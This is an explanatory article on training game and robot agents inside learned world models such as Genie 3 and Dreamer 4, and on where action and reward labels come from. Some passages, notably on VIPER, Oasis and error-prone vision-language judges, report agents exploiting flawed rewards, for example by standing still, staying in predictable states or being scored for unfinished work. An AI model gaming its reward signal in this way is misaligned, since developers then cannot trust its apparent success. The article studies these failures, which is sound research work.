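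The same self-improvement procedure works in a real game. In ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on, the initial agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After repeated rounds of practice, its average score passed the success threshold on all of them. In a second experiment, where Gemini also chose the practice tasks, the improved agent got further than the original, building a shelter within an hour of play.

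The evidence for Genie 3, however, comes only from generated worlds. IRIS and DIAMOND train agents in a model and then test them in the real game, where the scoring doesn't depend on the model's mistakes. SIMA 2 was tested in other worlds generated by Genie 3, and a Gemini model again assigned the scores. If Genie 3 gets some aspect of movement wrong, or Gemini overrates some kind of behaviour, the error would affect both the training and test scores. The experiment is reasonable evidence that an agent can improve at navigation in generated worlds, but it doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to a real game or a robot.

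SIMA 2 also learned most of its skills beforehand, from human recordings and training in real games, so the result gives little evidence about whether an agent could learn from scratch inside Genie, as DreamerV3 did in Minecraft. Nobody appears to have published a comparable training experiment in Genie 4, and Hadsell and colleagues list agents learning new skills in its worlds among the future applications. They describe an early robotics experiment in which a larger Gemini model plans a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while Genie 4 generates the scene. The Gemini model decides what the simulated robot will do, and no policy is learning.

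### An unlimited curriculum, within limits

DeepMind's main argument for training agents in Genie is that it could supply a wide variety of worlds. An agent that practises in a few games tends to learn their peculiarities, and building more games by hand is slow and expensive. A model that creates a new world from a sentence or a picture would remove this bottleneck. Parker-Holder and colleagues expect it to give agents a "limitless curriculum of novel worlds". Researchers could also type in rare events, such as a sudden storm, that an agent might otherwise never practise, and they can try different actions from the same starting frame to compare the consequences.

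SIMA 2's gains in the natural scenes slightly support the argument, since practice in varied cities helped in forests. The other three systems offer nothing similar. For example, DIAMOND's Breakout model can simulate only Breakout, and a new game requires new recordings and a new model.

However, the limits DeepMind lists for Genie 3 rule out much of what such a curriculum would need to teach. An agent can perform only a few actions directly, and most other changes to the world have to come from typed events. Consistent with this, SIMA 2's tasks in Genie 3 were mainly about navigation, whereas in its training games it also crafts tools, operates menus and builds things. Menus would be especially difficult, because text in Genie 3 and Genie 4 is often legible only if the prompt already contains it.

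Duration is an equally serious restriction. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond in Minecraft, so a world that lasts one to two minutes, or even several, cannot contain the whole task, though an agent could still practise short pieces of it. In Genie 4, visual drift increases with longer sessions and repeated changes to the scene.

Neither model simulates several independent agents reliably. An agent could learn to walk through a generated crowd, but training it to negotiate traffic or cooperate with a partner in a generated world would be risky, because the simulated people might not react as real ones would. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, a 2026 interview with the Genie team, Parker-Holder names human behaviour in unpredictable situations as a later challenge and the one with the greatest potential. The team compares the state of world models to that of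 language models in 2021.

DeepMind's list leaves out the question of speed. DIAMOND's policy trains on about 190 million simulated frames per game, and one Genie 3 session running at 24 frames per second would need about three months to generate as many. Many sessions could run in parallel, and an experienced agent such as SIMA 2 presumably needs far less practice than a policy that starts from scratch. But DeepMind has published neither the cost of a session nor the number of attempts SIMA 2 needed, so there is no way to tell whether training in Genie is cheaper than training in an ordinary game.

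These limits matter less for testing agents than for training them. A short simulation with a red door and a blue door is enough to check whether an agent follows instructions in an unfamiliar place, and a person watching the video can discard any run in which the simulator failed. Training has no such filter, so the policy also learns from the faulty runs.

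## Dreamer 4: training from recorded play alone

Genie can generate varied worlds. The first three Dreamers were built to train policies, but their world models were too lightweight to capture varied, detailed video. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind presented in September 2025, still trains its policy in imagination, but uses a large video model to do so. This world model has about 2 billion parameters and runs in real time on one graphics card. The policy learned to play Minecraft from recorded play, without interacting with the game during training.

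Dreamer 4 learns Minecraft only from 2,541 hours of recorded play by contractors, whom OpenAI had paid to produce training data for its own agent, VPT. The recordings contain 360-by-640-pixel video at 20 frames per second, the players' mouse and keyboard inputs, and a log of events such as crafting a pickaxe, which supplies the rewards.

### From video model to agent

Training has three phases, and the first builds the world model. A tokeniser compresses each frame to 8,192 numbers, about 1/84 of the 691,200 in the original. Unlike IRIS's tokeniser, it does not round them to entries in a fixed vocabulary. During training, a random share of each image, up to 90%, is hidden, and the network has to fill the gaps. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, this made the generated video more consistent. The tokeniser then stays fixed while a transformer, the dynamics model,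 learns to predict compressed frames from earlier frames and the player's actions. The dynamics model can also learn from video without actions, and needs action labels for only a small share of the video to learn the controls.

The second phase turns the world model into an agent. At every time step, the transformer receives an extra token that identifies the current task, which is one of 20, such as "mine iron ore". Small networks attached to this token's output predict the player's next actions and rewards. Learning to predict recorded actions is called behavioural cloning, because it produces a policy that copies the people in the recordings.

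The task token receives information from the frames and actions but never passes any to the frames. Otherwise the model might learn that diamonds appear whenever the task is "mine a diamond", whatever the player does. The training data are split in half for a similar reason. The policy learns to imitate only sequences in which a player completes one of the tasks, while the world model keeps learning from randomly chosen sequences. A world model trained mostly on successes would predict success too often.

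The third phase is reinforcement learning in imagination. The transformer is frozen, and only the small policy and value networks change. As in earlier Dreamers, the policy takes the model's internal state as input, not images. The learning rule, PMPO, depends only on whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, not on how much better or worse.

The rule also penalises the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the cloned policy. This keeps the policy close to behaviour that the recordings cover, which matters because Dreamer 4 collects no new data that could correct its world model.

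### Shortcut forcing

Dreamer 4's training method, shortcut forcing, combines two existing techniques to make the simulator fast and keep it stable when it runs on its own output. Like DIAMOND, it generates frames by removing noise, but it works on the compressed frames. The mixture of noise and frame depends on a signal level τ between 0 and 1:

z(τ) = (1 − τ) · noise + τ · clean frame

During training, Dreamer 4 gives every frame in a clip its own random signal level. An ordinary video diffusion model gives all the frames the same level, so it learns to generate a whole clip at once. With separate levels, Dreamer 4 is also trained to restore a very noisy frame that follows nearly clean ones. It has to do this in a rollout, where the past frames already exist and only the next one starts as noise.

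The other technique reduces the number of passes through the network. A standard model of this type estimates a velocity, the clean frame minus the noise, and follows it from noise to picture in many small steps. A few large steps work badly because the estimated velocity changes along the way. A shortcut model receives the step size as an extra input and learns to make one large step end where two steps of half the size would. Suppose two consecutive steps of size 1/8 have velocities of 1.0 and 0.6. Together they change a value by 0.125 + 0.075 = 0.2, so the model learns to output 0.8 for a single step of size 1/4, which makes the same change. The model learns only the smallest step directly from recorded frames, and it learns each larger step from the one half its size. Dreamer 4 generates each frame in four steps of size 1/4.

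Velocity is a poor thing to predict in long rollouts. It contains the random noise, so the network has to output fine-grained detail, and small errors in that detail accumulate from frame to frame. Dreamer 4 therefore predicts the clean frame and calculates the velocity from it:

velocity = (predicted clean frame − z(τ)) / (1 − τ)

Dreamer 4 also measures the training error on the clean frame and weights it by 0.9τ + 0.1. An error on a nearly clean input counts up to ten times as much as one on pure noise, where the model can do little better than predict an average.

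Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to the past frames while it generates the next one, which makes it less sensitive to small flaws in its earlier output. The paper gives the signal level of these frames as 0.1, but that would be 90% noise on the paper's scale, so the intended level is presumably 10% noise.

### What each change bought

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap started from a plain video diffusion model and added their changes one at a time. They trained every version for 48 hours and had it generate 1,024 videos of about 20 seconds each. Each row of the table includes all the changes above it, and lower FVD means more realistic video.

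| Change | Seconds per training step | Frames per second | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model, 64 passes per frame | 9.8 | 0.8 | 306 |
| 4 passes per frame | 9.8 | 9.1 | 875 |
| Shortcut training | 9.8 | 9.1 | 329 |
| Predict the clean frame | 9.8 | 9.1 | 326 |
| Measure the error on the clean frame | 9.8 | 9.1 | 151 |
| Give cleaner inputs more weight | 9.8 | 9.1 | 102 |
| Mix many short clips with a few long ones | 1.5 | 9.1 | 80 |
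| Relate frames to each other only in every fourth layer | 0.6 | 18.9 | 70 |
| Share stored data between attention heads | 0.5 | 23.2 | 71 |
| Relate only matching positions across frames | 0.4 | 30.1 | 91 |
| Add spare "register" tokens | 0.5 | 28.9 | 91 |
| 128 tokens per frame instead of 64 | 0.8 | 25.7 | 66 |
| 256 tokens per frame | 1.7 | 21.4 | 57 |

Cutting the number of passes from 64 to four made the model 11 times faster but nearly tripled its FVD, a measure of video quality on which lower is better. Shortcut training recovered most of the lost quality.

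Predicting the clean frame made almost no difference until the researchers also measured the error on that frame, which cut FVD from 326 to 151. They suspect that clean targets have more structure and so produce fewer of the errors that accumulate. But once the network predicts the clean frame, the squared error in the velocity is just the squared error in the frame divided by (1 − τ)². At τ = 0.9, the velocity loss counts the same mistake 100 times as heavily. The drop in FVD therefore comes from weighting the noise levels differently.

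The changes to the transformer mostly made the model faster. Every version trained for the same 48 hours, so faster training steps also meant more of them, which probably explains some of the improvement in video quality. One change worsened the video score from 71 to 91, but it saved enough time to quadruple the tokens per frame, and the final model still exceeds Minecraft's 20 frames per second on one data-centre graphics card. Training takes much more hardware, between 256 and 1,024 of Google's TPU chips.

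The researchers calculated FVD on clips of 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, so a house that changes shape when the player looks away for five seconds would hardly affect the score. The register tokens, for example, left FVD unchanged, although the researchers judged by eye that the tokens made the video more consistent over time.

### Diamonds without practice in the game

In the final test, the policy played 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes in the real game, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory. It observed the game only through the screen image and acted through the ordinary mouse and keyboard, without DreamerV3's simplified crafting and block-breaking.

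The agent received a fixed list of 25 instructions, from "mine 10 logs" through each tool to "mine diamonds", so it had to carry out the steps but not work out their order.

Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. When it found one, it took 20.7 minutes on average. Only seven episodes produced a diamond, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.4%. A competing agent, which was trained to imitate the same players but started from Google's Gemma 3 vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes and never found a diamond.

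This is stronger evidence than SIMA 2's improvement inside Genie 3, because success was measured in the real game. It shows that a policy can learn useful things in a simulator built only from recordings, but not that the policy can find diamonds with any reliability.

### Cloning, representations and imagination

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap also trained simpler agents on the contractor recordings. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item.

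| Agent | Crafting table | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, fine-tuned, no online practice | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from scratch, no instructions | 63.8 | 33.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from the world model, no instructions | 90.6 | 77.3 | 38.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from scratch, with instructions | 93.5 | 86.5 | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
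| Cloning from Gemma 3, with instructions | 97.2 | 94.1 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from the world model, with instructions | 99.1 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 (the agent above, plus imagination training) | 98.5 | 96.6 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Plain behavioral cloning on the contractors' actions was enough to get past the early game, where VPT mostly failed. Step-by-step instructions also raised the success rate for stone pickaxes from 8.8% to 53.8% without any world model. A large part of Dreamer 4's advantage over VPT therefore comes from these instructions, which VPT did not have.

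Starting the policy from the world model made the largest difference in the later game. With the same instructions, it raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 0.6% with cloning from scratch to 16.9%, before any reinforcement learning. A network that predicts the next frame has to represent which objects are on the screen and how they respond, and a policy needs much the same information. Starting from the world model also worked better than starting from Gemma 3, which was trained with more computation and data but not specifically on Minecraft video. The comparison with cloning from scratch is imperfect, because the world model learned from all 2,541 hours and the cloned agents learned only from sequences in which a task succeeded.

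Imagination training changed almost nothing up to the stone pickaxe, where the cloned policy already did well, but it helped more as the items became harder. The gains compound along the chain of items. In episodes where it had a furnace, the cloned policy got an iron ingot about 54% of the time, compared with 68% for Dreamer 4. In episodes with an ingot, the cloned policy made an iron pickaxe about 61% of the time, compared with 73% for Dreamer 4. Dreamer 4 was also faster, reaching the iron pickaxe in 13.3 minutes, compared with 17.0 for the cloned policy. Its discount factor of 0.997 halves the value of a reward for every 231 steps of delay, or about 12 seconds if each frame is a step, whereas training a policy only to copy people does not reward speed.

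The agent with imagination training collected all seven diamonds. If the two agents had been equally good, a split that one-sided would occur by chance about once in 64 times. This is reasonable evidence that imagination training helped with diamonds, though the calculation doesn't account for variation between training runs. The evidence for iron pickaxes is much stronger because it comes from hundreds of successes.

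### "100 times less data"

According to the project page for *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Dreamer 4 beat VPT "while using 100 times less data". VPT's policy learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube gameplay, 106 times as much as Dreamer 4 had. OpenAI guessed the key presses in those videos with a labelling network it had trained on the contractor recordings.

But most of this saving in data doesn't come from the world model. Plain behavioral cloning from scratch, without instructions, used no more data than Dreamer 4 and made a crafting table in 63.8% of episodes, compared with VPT's 4.7%. VPT did collect a log more often (84.3% against 71.4%) and about twice as fast. The agents also differ in other ways, such as VPT's much smaller input image of 128 by 128 pixels.

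The comparison with VPT shows that a modern agent can learn more from 2,541 hours of real actions than VPT learned from a far larger set of guessed ones. The last two rows of the table are the fair comparison for imagination training, because both use the same data. Imagination training raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0%, a large improvement but far from a hundredfold saving in data. Nobody has tested whether Dreamer 4 would do better with the YouTube videos added.

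### A person plays inside the model

A simulator can produce realistic frames and still break the rules of the game, so Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap had a person play inside several Minecraft world models. The player started from a given image and attempted 16 tasks, such as digging a pit, building a wall of planks, riding a boat and using a furnace.

| Model | Speed on one graphics card (frames per second) | Context | Tasks completed |
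|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid-v1 | 44 | 1.0 s | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis, small | 20 | 1.6 s | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis, large | about 5 | 1.6 s | 5 of 16 |
| Dreamer 4 | 21 | 9.6 s | 14 of 16 |

The large Oasis model handled tasks such as opening a door or placing a torch. But when the player placed a few blocks, it soon filled the scene with structures that nobody had built, whereas Dreamer 4 let the player build a wall block by block. Oasis seems to have learned that a few blocks in a row usually precede a building, but not that each block needs a click. A policy trained in Oasis could therefore be rewarded for a wall after placing only three blocks.

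Dreamer 4's developers chose the tasks, and there were only 16, but the gap is wide and the other models' failures are easy to recognise. The test could not include Genie 3, because its controls are limited to moving the camera and one general "interact" button.

Dreamer 4's memory still covers only the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds, which is six times as much as Oasis but far less than the minute or so that DeepMind reports for Genie 3. Anything off screen for longer than that can change. Inventory items are sometimes unreadable or turn into other items, which matters in a game about collecting and combining them. The policy has the same window, so it cannot remember most of what it has done in an hour-long episode. The list of instructions probably makes up for part of this, because the current instruction indicates how far the agent has got.

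### Rebuilds and a stronger rival

DeepMind did not release Dreamer 4's code, so other developers have had to rebuild it from the paper. *Building World Model from Scratch* describes Kang-il Lee's attempt with four graphics cards. With a context of 64 frames instead of 192, the model partly learned Minecraft's crafting menu and block placement, but its frames blurred after a few steps. On a robot-arm dataset, objects changed size. Lee's Minecraft model had not finished training, so the attempt is better evidence of how much computation the method needs than of whether it works.

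A better-funded rebuild came closer to Dreamer 4. Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model that simulates Minecraft in real time on one graphics card. Diego Martì Monso, Francesco Sacco and Edward Hu built it with computing power from the company Reactor. Comparing two optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights, alone took about 400 hours on high-end graphics cards. The model predicts clean frames but its training error is measured on velocities, the combination that scored 326 in DeepMind's table. Its developers found this more stable than predicting velocities directly, so the best choice may depend on the rest of the set-up.

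As of July 2026, OpenDreamer had only the simulator and no policy. IamCreateAI has also published weights for a Minecraft world model of similar size without an agent. *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)* covers the whole pipeline, including imagination training, but only on one simple task, catching a ball in a cup. These projects support DeepMind's account of the simulator, but none repeats the diamond experiment, so the only evidence for the 0.7% and the gains from imagination training is still DeepMind's own runs.

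In October 2026, a group at MIT beat Dreamer 4's diamond score without any imagination training. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, introduced Mirror, which generates a video of the task going well and then works out which actions would produce it. The video comes from a 14-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, trained on internet video and then adapted to Minecraft. A second network translates each change between frames into mouse and keyboard actions. For the offline test, it learned from about 3,000 hours of contractor recordings. Mirror found diamonds in 7 of 128 episodes (5.5%), compared with 7 of 1,000 (0.7%) for Dreamer 4.

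Ryu and colleagues argue that the difference comes from how the two systems divide the problem. Dreamer 4 has to learn both how the game responds and what to do in it from scarce recordings that include actions, whereas a video planner can learn both from plentiful video without action labels. This is only partly fair to Dreamer 4, because its world model can also learn mostly from unlabelled video, although its policy does depend on recorded actions. Mirror also has an advantage in rollouts because it replans from the real screen after every step, so it doesn't build on its own mistakes.

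The experiment does not isolate this difference in design, because Mirror's planner has seven times as many parameters as Dreamer 4 and far broader pretraining, and the two agents get their instructions through different procedures. DeepMind has not published how Dreamer 4 decides when to move from one step to the next, so Ryu and colleagues wrote their own rules, which check the player's inventory and health. Still, the result seriously challenges the idea that reinforcement learning in a simulator is the best use of recorded play. A direct test would add imagination training to an agent that starts from an equally large pretrained video model.

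Neither score is close to good human play. Ryu and colleagues cite the VPT study's finding that people given 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe collect diamonds in 15% of attempts. Other AI systems have gone much further in the game by other means, as the title of *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) indicates. The offline diamond task is still useful because it tests how much an agent can learn from recordings of mouse and keyboard play.

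That question is the more important one for robots, because a half-trained policy can break things. Embo (2026), a start-up whose team includes developers of Dreamer, plans to pretrain a model on internet video, fine-tune it on experience from humanoid robots and then improve it with practice in imagined scenes. It has raised $110 million and has not yet published any results.

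## Where the action and reward labels come from

Dreamer 4 was trained on Minecraft recordings that included the players' inputs and a log of game events. Minecraft videos on YouTube lack both, as does most footage of people driving or cooking. Whether learned simulators can be used beyond games depends partly on how much video with these records they need.

### Four kinds of label

An action label records what the player did at a step, and conditioning on actions makes a simulator controllable. A reward label records how much the player earned at that step, and an episode-end label marks whether the game was over. Together, rewards and episode ends define the return that a policy learns to maximise. A task description states what the player was supposed to be doing, which lets one policy learn several tasks. For example, breaking a stone block should earn a reward when the task is to mine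 stone but not when the task is to collect wood.

| System | Actions | Rewards | Episode ends | Task descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | the agent's own choices | from the game or simulator | from the game or simulator | none, one agent per task |
| IRIS | the agent's own choices | from the game | from the game | none, one agent per game |
| DIAMOND, Atari | the agent's own choices | from the game | from the game | none, one agent per game |
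| DIAMOND, Counter-Strike | recorded inputs of human players | none | none | none |
| Genie (2024) | none in the data; the model infers eight latent actions | none | none | none |
| Dreamer 4 | recorded mouse and keyboard inputs | from the event log | a term in the formula for returns | one of 20 task codes, from the event log |

An agent that collects its own experience gets the labels automatically, because it chooses the actions itself and the game returns the reward and the end signal after each one. Recordings made by someone else contain only the labels that the recorder saved. Genie's latent actions can replace missing key presses, but Genie has no substitute for missing rewards.

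### How many actions a simulator needs

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* tests how much of the video needs action labels. The researchers trained Dreamer 4's world model on all 2,541 hours of Minecraft video, but supplied the players' actions for only 0, 10, 100, 1,000 or all 2,541 hours. Where actions were missing, the transformer received a learned placeholder instead. Each model then predicted 16 frames of unfamiliar play, and the researchers compared these with the real frames by PSNR, which measures pixel accuracy, and SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. They express each result as a share of what full labelling gains:

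(score with some labels − score with none) / (score with all labels − score with none)

| Video with action labels | Share of the gain, PSNR | Share of the gain, SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Overworld only, tested in the Nether and End | 76% | 80% |

Training with 4% of the labels therefore gave most of the benefit. A model trained without actions can still learn what usually happens next, for instance that the view turns left, turns right or stays put. The labelled hours only have to teach it which input leads to which outcome. The researchers also made the test harder than necessary by labelling the first hours in the dataset instead of a random sample, which would have covered more players and worlds.

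The last row of the table tests whether the model can follow actions in places where it had no action labels. Minecraft's ordinary world, the Overworld, has forests and oceans. The Nether is full of lava and red blocks, and the End has yellow blocks and black towers. The researchers sorted the five-minute recordings by whether the player had handled an item from the Nether or the End. They left out two sets of long free play, in which players might have carried such items home. The model trained on video from all three places but received actions only for the Overworld, and it still followed actions fairly well in the other two. The unlabelled video was necessary, because a model trained on Overworld video alone did poorly when it started from a Nether frame.

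This is good evidence that a simulator can get by with few action labels, but the test has limits. Sixteen frames last only 0.8 seconds, and a rare input such as a click in the crafting menu hardly affects the average. The controls also work the same way in all three places, so the test does not show that labels from one game or robot would carry over to another. The researchers did not train a policy in any of these sparsely labelled models. Dreamer 4's policy starts by copying recorded actions, so it may need many more action labels than the simulator does.

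Another way to reduce the need for action labels is to start with a model already trained on internet video. In *Pre-Trained Video Generative Models as World Simulators*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add two small layers to each transformer block of such a model to adjust each frame according to its action. For games, they describe each action in words, because a model trained with text prompts hasn't learned what a bare action number means. They also give more weight in the loss to pixels that change between frames, since an action's effects usually appear there.

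### How each system learns its rewards

DreamerV3's reward predictor, a small network on the latent state, assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of values. If the reward is 3 and the nearest fixed values are 2 and 4, the training target puts half the probability on each. Because the predictor outputs a distribution, it can also represent rewards that depend on chance. If opening a chest earns 0 or 100 with equal probability, the predictor can put half its probability near each value, and the policy learns from the average.

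IRIS's transformer predicts rewards and episode ends from the same history as the next frame. In Gopher, where the player protects carrots from rodents, it learned that plugging a hole or killing a rodent earns points and that the episode ends when a rodent reaches the carrots. Predicting that ending matters as much as predicting the points, because losing the carrots doesn't itself lower the score. A policy trained in a model that didn't predict episode ends would have much less incentive to defend the carrots.

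DIAMOND predicts rewards with a separate network that combines convolutional layers, which process the image, with a recurrent part. Alonso and colleagues kept it apart from the diffusion model because a reward is a single number and extracting useful features from a diffusion model is difficult, so they thought combining the two would make the world model needlessly complex. The separation also means a developer could train a new reward network for a different goal without changing the frame generator. However, nothing forces the two networks to agree, so the diffusion model could draw a broken brick while the reward network outputs zero.

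Dreamer 4's reward head is attached to the task token, so its prediction depends on the current task. The reward is 1 when a player completes the task and 0 otherwise. The head predicts several rewards at once, up to eight steps ahead, and its loss is

−Σₙ ln p(rₜ₊ₙ | hₜ)

where hₜ is the output of the task token at step t and n runs from 0 to 8.

Dreamer 4's rewards were available because Minecraft records events such as a player picking up an iron ingot. The model can learn the controls from partly labelled video, but it still depends on the event log for reward labels.

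### An environment without a task

A policy can turn, shoot and walk through the map in DIAMOND's Counter-Strike model, and the model generates frames to match. But the model does not signal when an opponent dies or a team wins the round. Every sequence of actions therefore has a return of zero, so reinforcement learning cannot favor one action over another.

People can play in a world model that returns no reward because they bring their own goals, but a policy learns only to maximize its reward. Training a policy in the model therefore requires it to return a reward with each new frame, as He and colleagues describe.

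Adding a reward is easier than building a simulator, since one world model can serve many goals. But someone has to decide what counts as success and then detect it in generated frames, where no game program is running to log events.

### A goal reached once in 10,000 steps

A model can fail to learn rewards even when every label is correct. Suppose players reach the goal in one of every 10,000 recorded steps, which is about once every eight minutes at Minecraft's 20 frames per second. A reward model that always predicts zero would be 99.99% accurate, but it would be useless because every imagined rollout would have zero reward.

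Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, does little to fix this. A model that gives every step a success probability of 0.0001 has an average loss of about 0.001, so learning to recognise the goal perfectly would reduce the loss by only that much. An improvement this small can easily be neglected when the same network is also learning to predict video. Dreamer 4 divides each part of its loss by that part's typical size, which keeps large terms from overwhelming small ones.

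Dreamer 4 also benefits from training on a mixture of half random sequences and half sequences in which a player completes a task. At 256 frames, the length of its longer sequences, only about 2.6% of random sequences would contain the goal, compared with about 51% of sequences in the mixture. If each successful sequence has one rewarded frame, the mixture raises the share of rewarded frames from 0.01% to 0.2%, and recognising the goal lowers the loss by about 14 times as much as it would with random sequences alone.

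Because the mixture contains so many successes, the reward head may predict success too readily in doubtful cases. Dreamer 4 trains its video predictor only on the random half to avoid the same risk. Splitting the data also doesn't by itself balance the tasks, and players collect logs far more often than diamonds.

Resampling can repeat a rare event only if it is in the recorded data. Micheli and colleagues call the online version of this the "double exploration problem". The agent must first reach a new part of the game by chance in the real environment so that the world model can learn it, and then the policy has to find it again in imagination. In Frostbite, the player can leave the first level only through a long and unlikely series of actions, building an igloo and returning to it. IRIS's world model had trouble simulating the later levels, and the agent scored 259 against a human's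 4,335. In Krull, where levels change more often, IRIS scored 6,616 against a human's 2,666. Agents that learn in imagination can avoid the problem, though, since STORM scored 1,316 in Frostbite with the same amount of real experience.

### Rewarding whatever looks like expert play

When no rewards exist, a video model can provide them. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced VIPER, which trains a transformer to predict the next frame in videos of experts and then freezes it. An agent practises in the real environment, and at each step it earns

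ln p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ₋ₖ, …, xₜ) + β · exploration bonus

The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the video model gave to the frame the agent actually reached, and k sets how many earlier frames the model uses. A probability of 0.5 gives a reward of −0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives −4.6. Behaviour that resembles the expert's therefore scores higher, and the method does not need the expert's actions. The agent can be DreamerV3, whose reward head then learns to predict VIPER's scores as it would game points.

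Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 28 tasks. On 15 control tasks it performed nearly as well as an expert trained with dense rewards and exact positions instead of images. On seven Atari games it came close to the performance of an agent trained on the real score. On six simulated robot-arm tasks it did better than an agent trained on the true reward, because that reward arrived only after a long series of correct moves, while VIPER's arrived at every step.

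This is strong evidence that likelihood can work as a reward, but it doesn't show how to get expert videos without reward labels or other privileged information. For the control tasks and Atari, the videos came from agents trained on the true rewards, and Escontrela and colleagues kept only the best 50 or 100 of every 1,000 episodes. For the robot arm, they came from a planning program with access to exact positions.

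VIPER also failed in several instructive ways:

- **An unfamiliar scoreboard.** In the expert's games of Pong, the opponent never scored. As soon as the opponent won a point against the learning agent, the screen no longer matched anything in the videos, the reward became noisy and the agent played erratically. Hiding the scoreboard from the video model made play more stable.
- **Standing still.** The robot arm starts slowly, so consecutive frames are almost identical, and the model gave a high likelihood to an arm that did not move. Using only every fourth frame solved this.
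- **Predictable states.** If the videos contain random events, an agent can earn more by staying where the next frame is easy to predict than by doing the task.
- **Lost objects.** When the video model compresses frames too far, it can lose the ball in Breakout, and then the reward cannot depend on it.

The formula includes the bonus because the most likely behaviour is not typical behaviour. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely result of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but a typical result has about 600. An agent that maximises likelihood alone drifts toward behaviour that, like 1,000 heads, is highly likely but atypical. When Escontrela and colleagues removed the bonus, the agent's behaviour collapsed.

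An ordinary world model cannot provide this kind of reward. It is trained to predict the results of both good and bad play accurately, so it also assigns a high likelihood to failure.

### Exploring without a reward

The exploration bonus needs no labels. Escontrela and colleagues used Plan2Explore with DreamerV3. Much like Simulus's bonus, it rewards the agent for reaching states on which several small prediction networks disagree.

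Such a bonus can help with the problem in Frostbite because it leads the agent to places it would rarely reach by chance, so the recordings include them. It does not replace a task, since an agent in Minecraft could keep earning the bonus by entering new caves without ever making a pickaxe. Somebody still has to label the goal, but can do so after the agent has collected the data.

### Gemini as the judge

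The SIMA Team had Gemini score videos of the agent's attempts because it needed a reward that would work in any 3D world, including worlds generated by Genie 3, which have no game program underneath. The score depends on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The team adjusted the wording of the prompt until the scores agreed with human choices between pairs of attempts on a small set of videos.

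When Gemini also sets the tasks, it suggests instructions that look achievable from the agent's current position and focuses on skills with low scores. In ASKA, a Viking game, SIMA 2 at first struggled with a crafting menu unlike those in its training games, but learned to use it after Gemini assigned extra practice.

On the fixed set of ASKA tasks, the improved agent's average score eventually exceeded that of people with several hours of experience in the game. This doesn't show that the agent played better, because Gemini scored both and only the agent had trained on Gemini's scores. The shelter that the improved agent built is better evidence of progress, because whether it stands in the real game doesn't depend on Gemini's scoring.

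Agreeing on which of two attempts is better is also easier than agreeing on whether an attempt succeeded. A judge can correctly rank a clumsy attempt above a hopeless one and still score both above 50, the threshold for success.

### How often such judges are wrong

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 public sources. Each model received the instruction and the recording and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. Its score was balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.50.

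The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77, so it was wrong about one time in four. GPT-4o reached 0.69, though an earlier project, WorldGym, had measured it at 0.89 on a single dataset. Testing on one source can therefore make a judge look much better than it is. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored between 0.50 and 0.63, worse than all the general-purpose models except the smallest.

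The models judged well when success meant that an object had visibly moved. On assembly tasks, where a peg may stop just short of its hole, no model exceeded 0.60, because the decisive evidence occupies a few dozen pixels. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to answer "success", even with longer reasoning. The best model tested dates from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But all the recordings show robot arms, and models may do worse at judging generated worlds, where objects can also change shape or vanish.

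*RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of reward-labelling mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robots. The model gave the full 5 points to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it, and only 2 points to one in which the robot had pulled a drawer open as instructed. Training a policy on such scores reinforces the wrong behaviour and weakens the signal it should learn from.

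When successes are rare, most of the attempts that a 77%-accurate judge labels as successes can be failures. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, and the judge correctly labels about 77% of the successes and 77% of the failures. It will approve about 8 of the 10 successes, but also about 21 of the 90 failures. Nearly three quarters of the approved attempts would then be failures, so the policy would train mostly on bad examples. This problem is worst early in training, when most attempts fail.

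Some of the errors are avoidable. Navasardyan and colleagues had the model first mark the part of the image that would settle the question, then judge a cropped version of the recording. This raised the best judge's balanced accuracy by 2.3 points, correcting 223 judgements but making 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three best models produced a similarly small gain at roughly three times the cost.

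A developer can also reduce false success labels by requiring more confidence from the labeling model. *VLAW* (2026), a method for improving a robot policy together with its world model, uses a fine-tuned vision-language model to label attempts as successes or failures. Asking this model for a plain yes or no produced too many false successes, so *VLAW* counts an attempt as a success only if the model assigns "yes" a probability above 0.8. This reduced false successes substantially.

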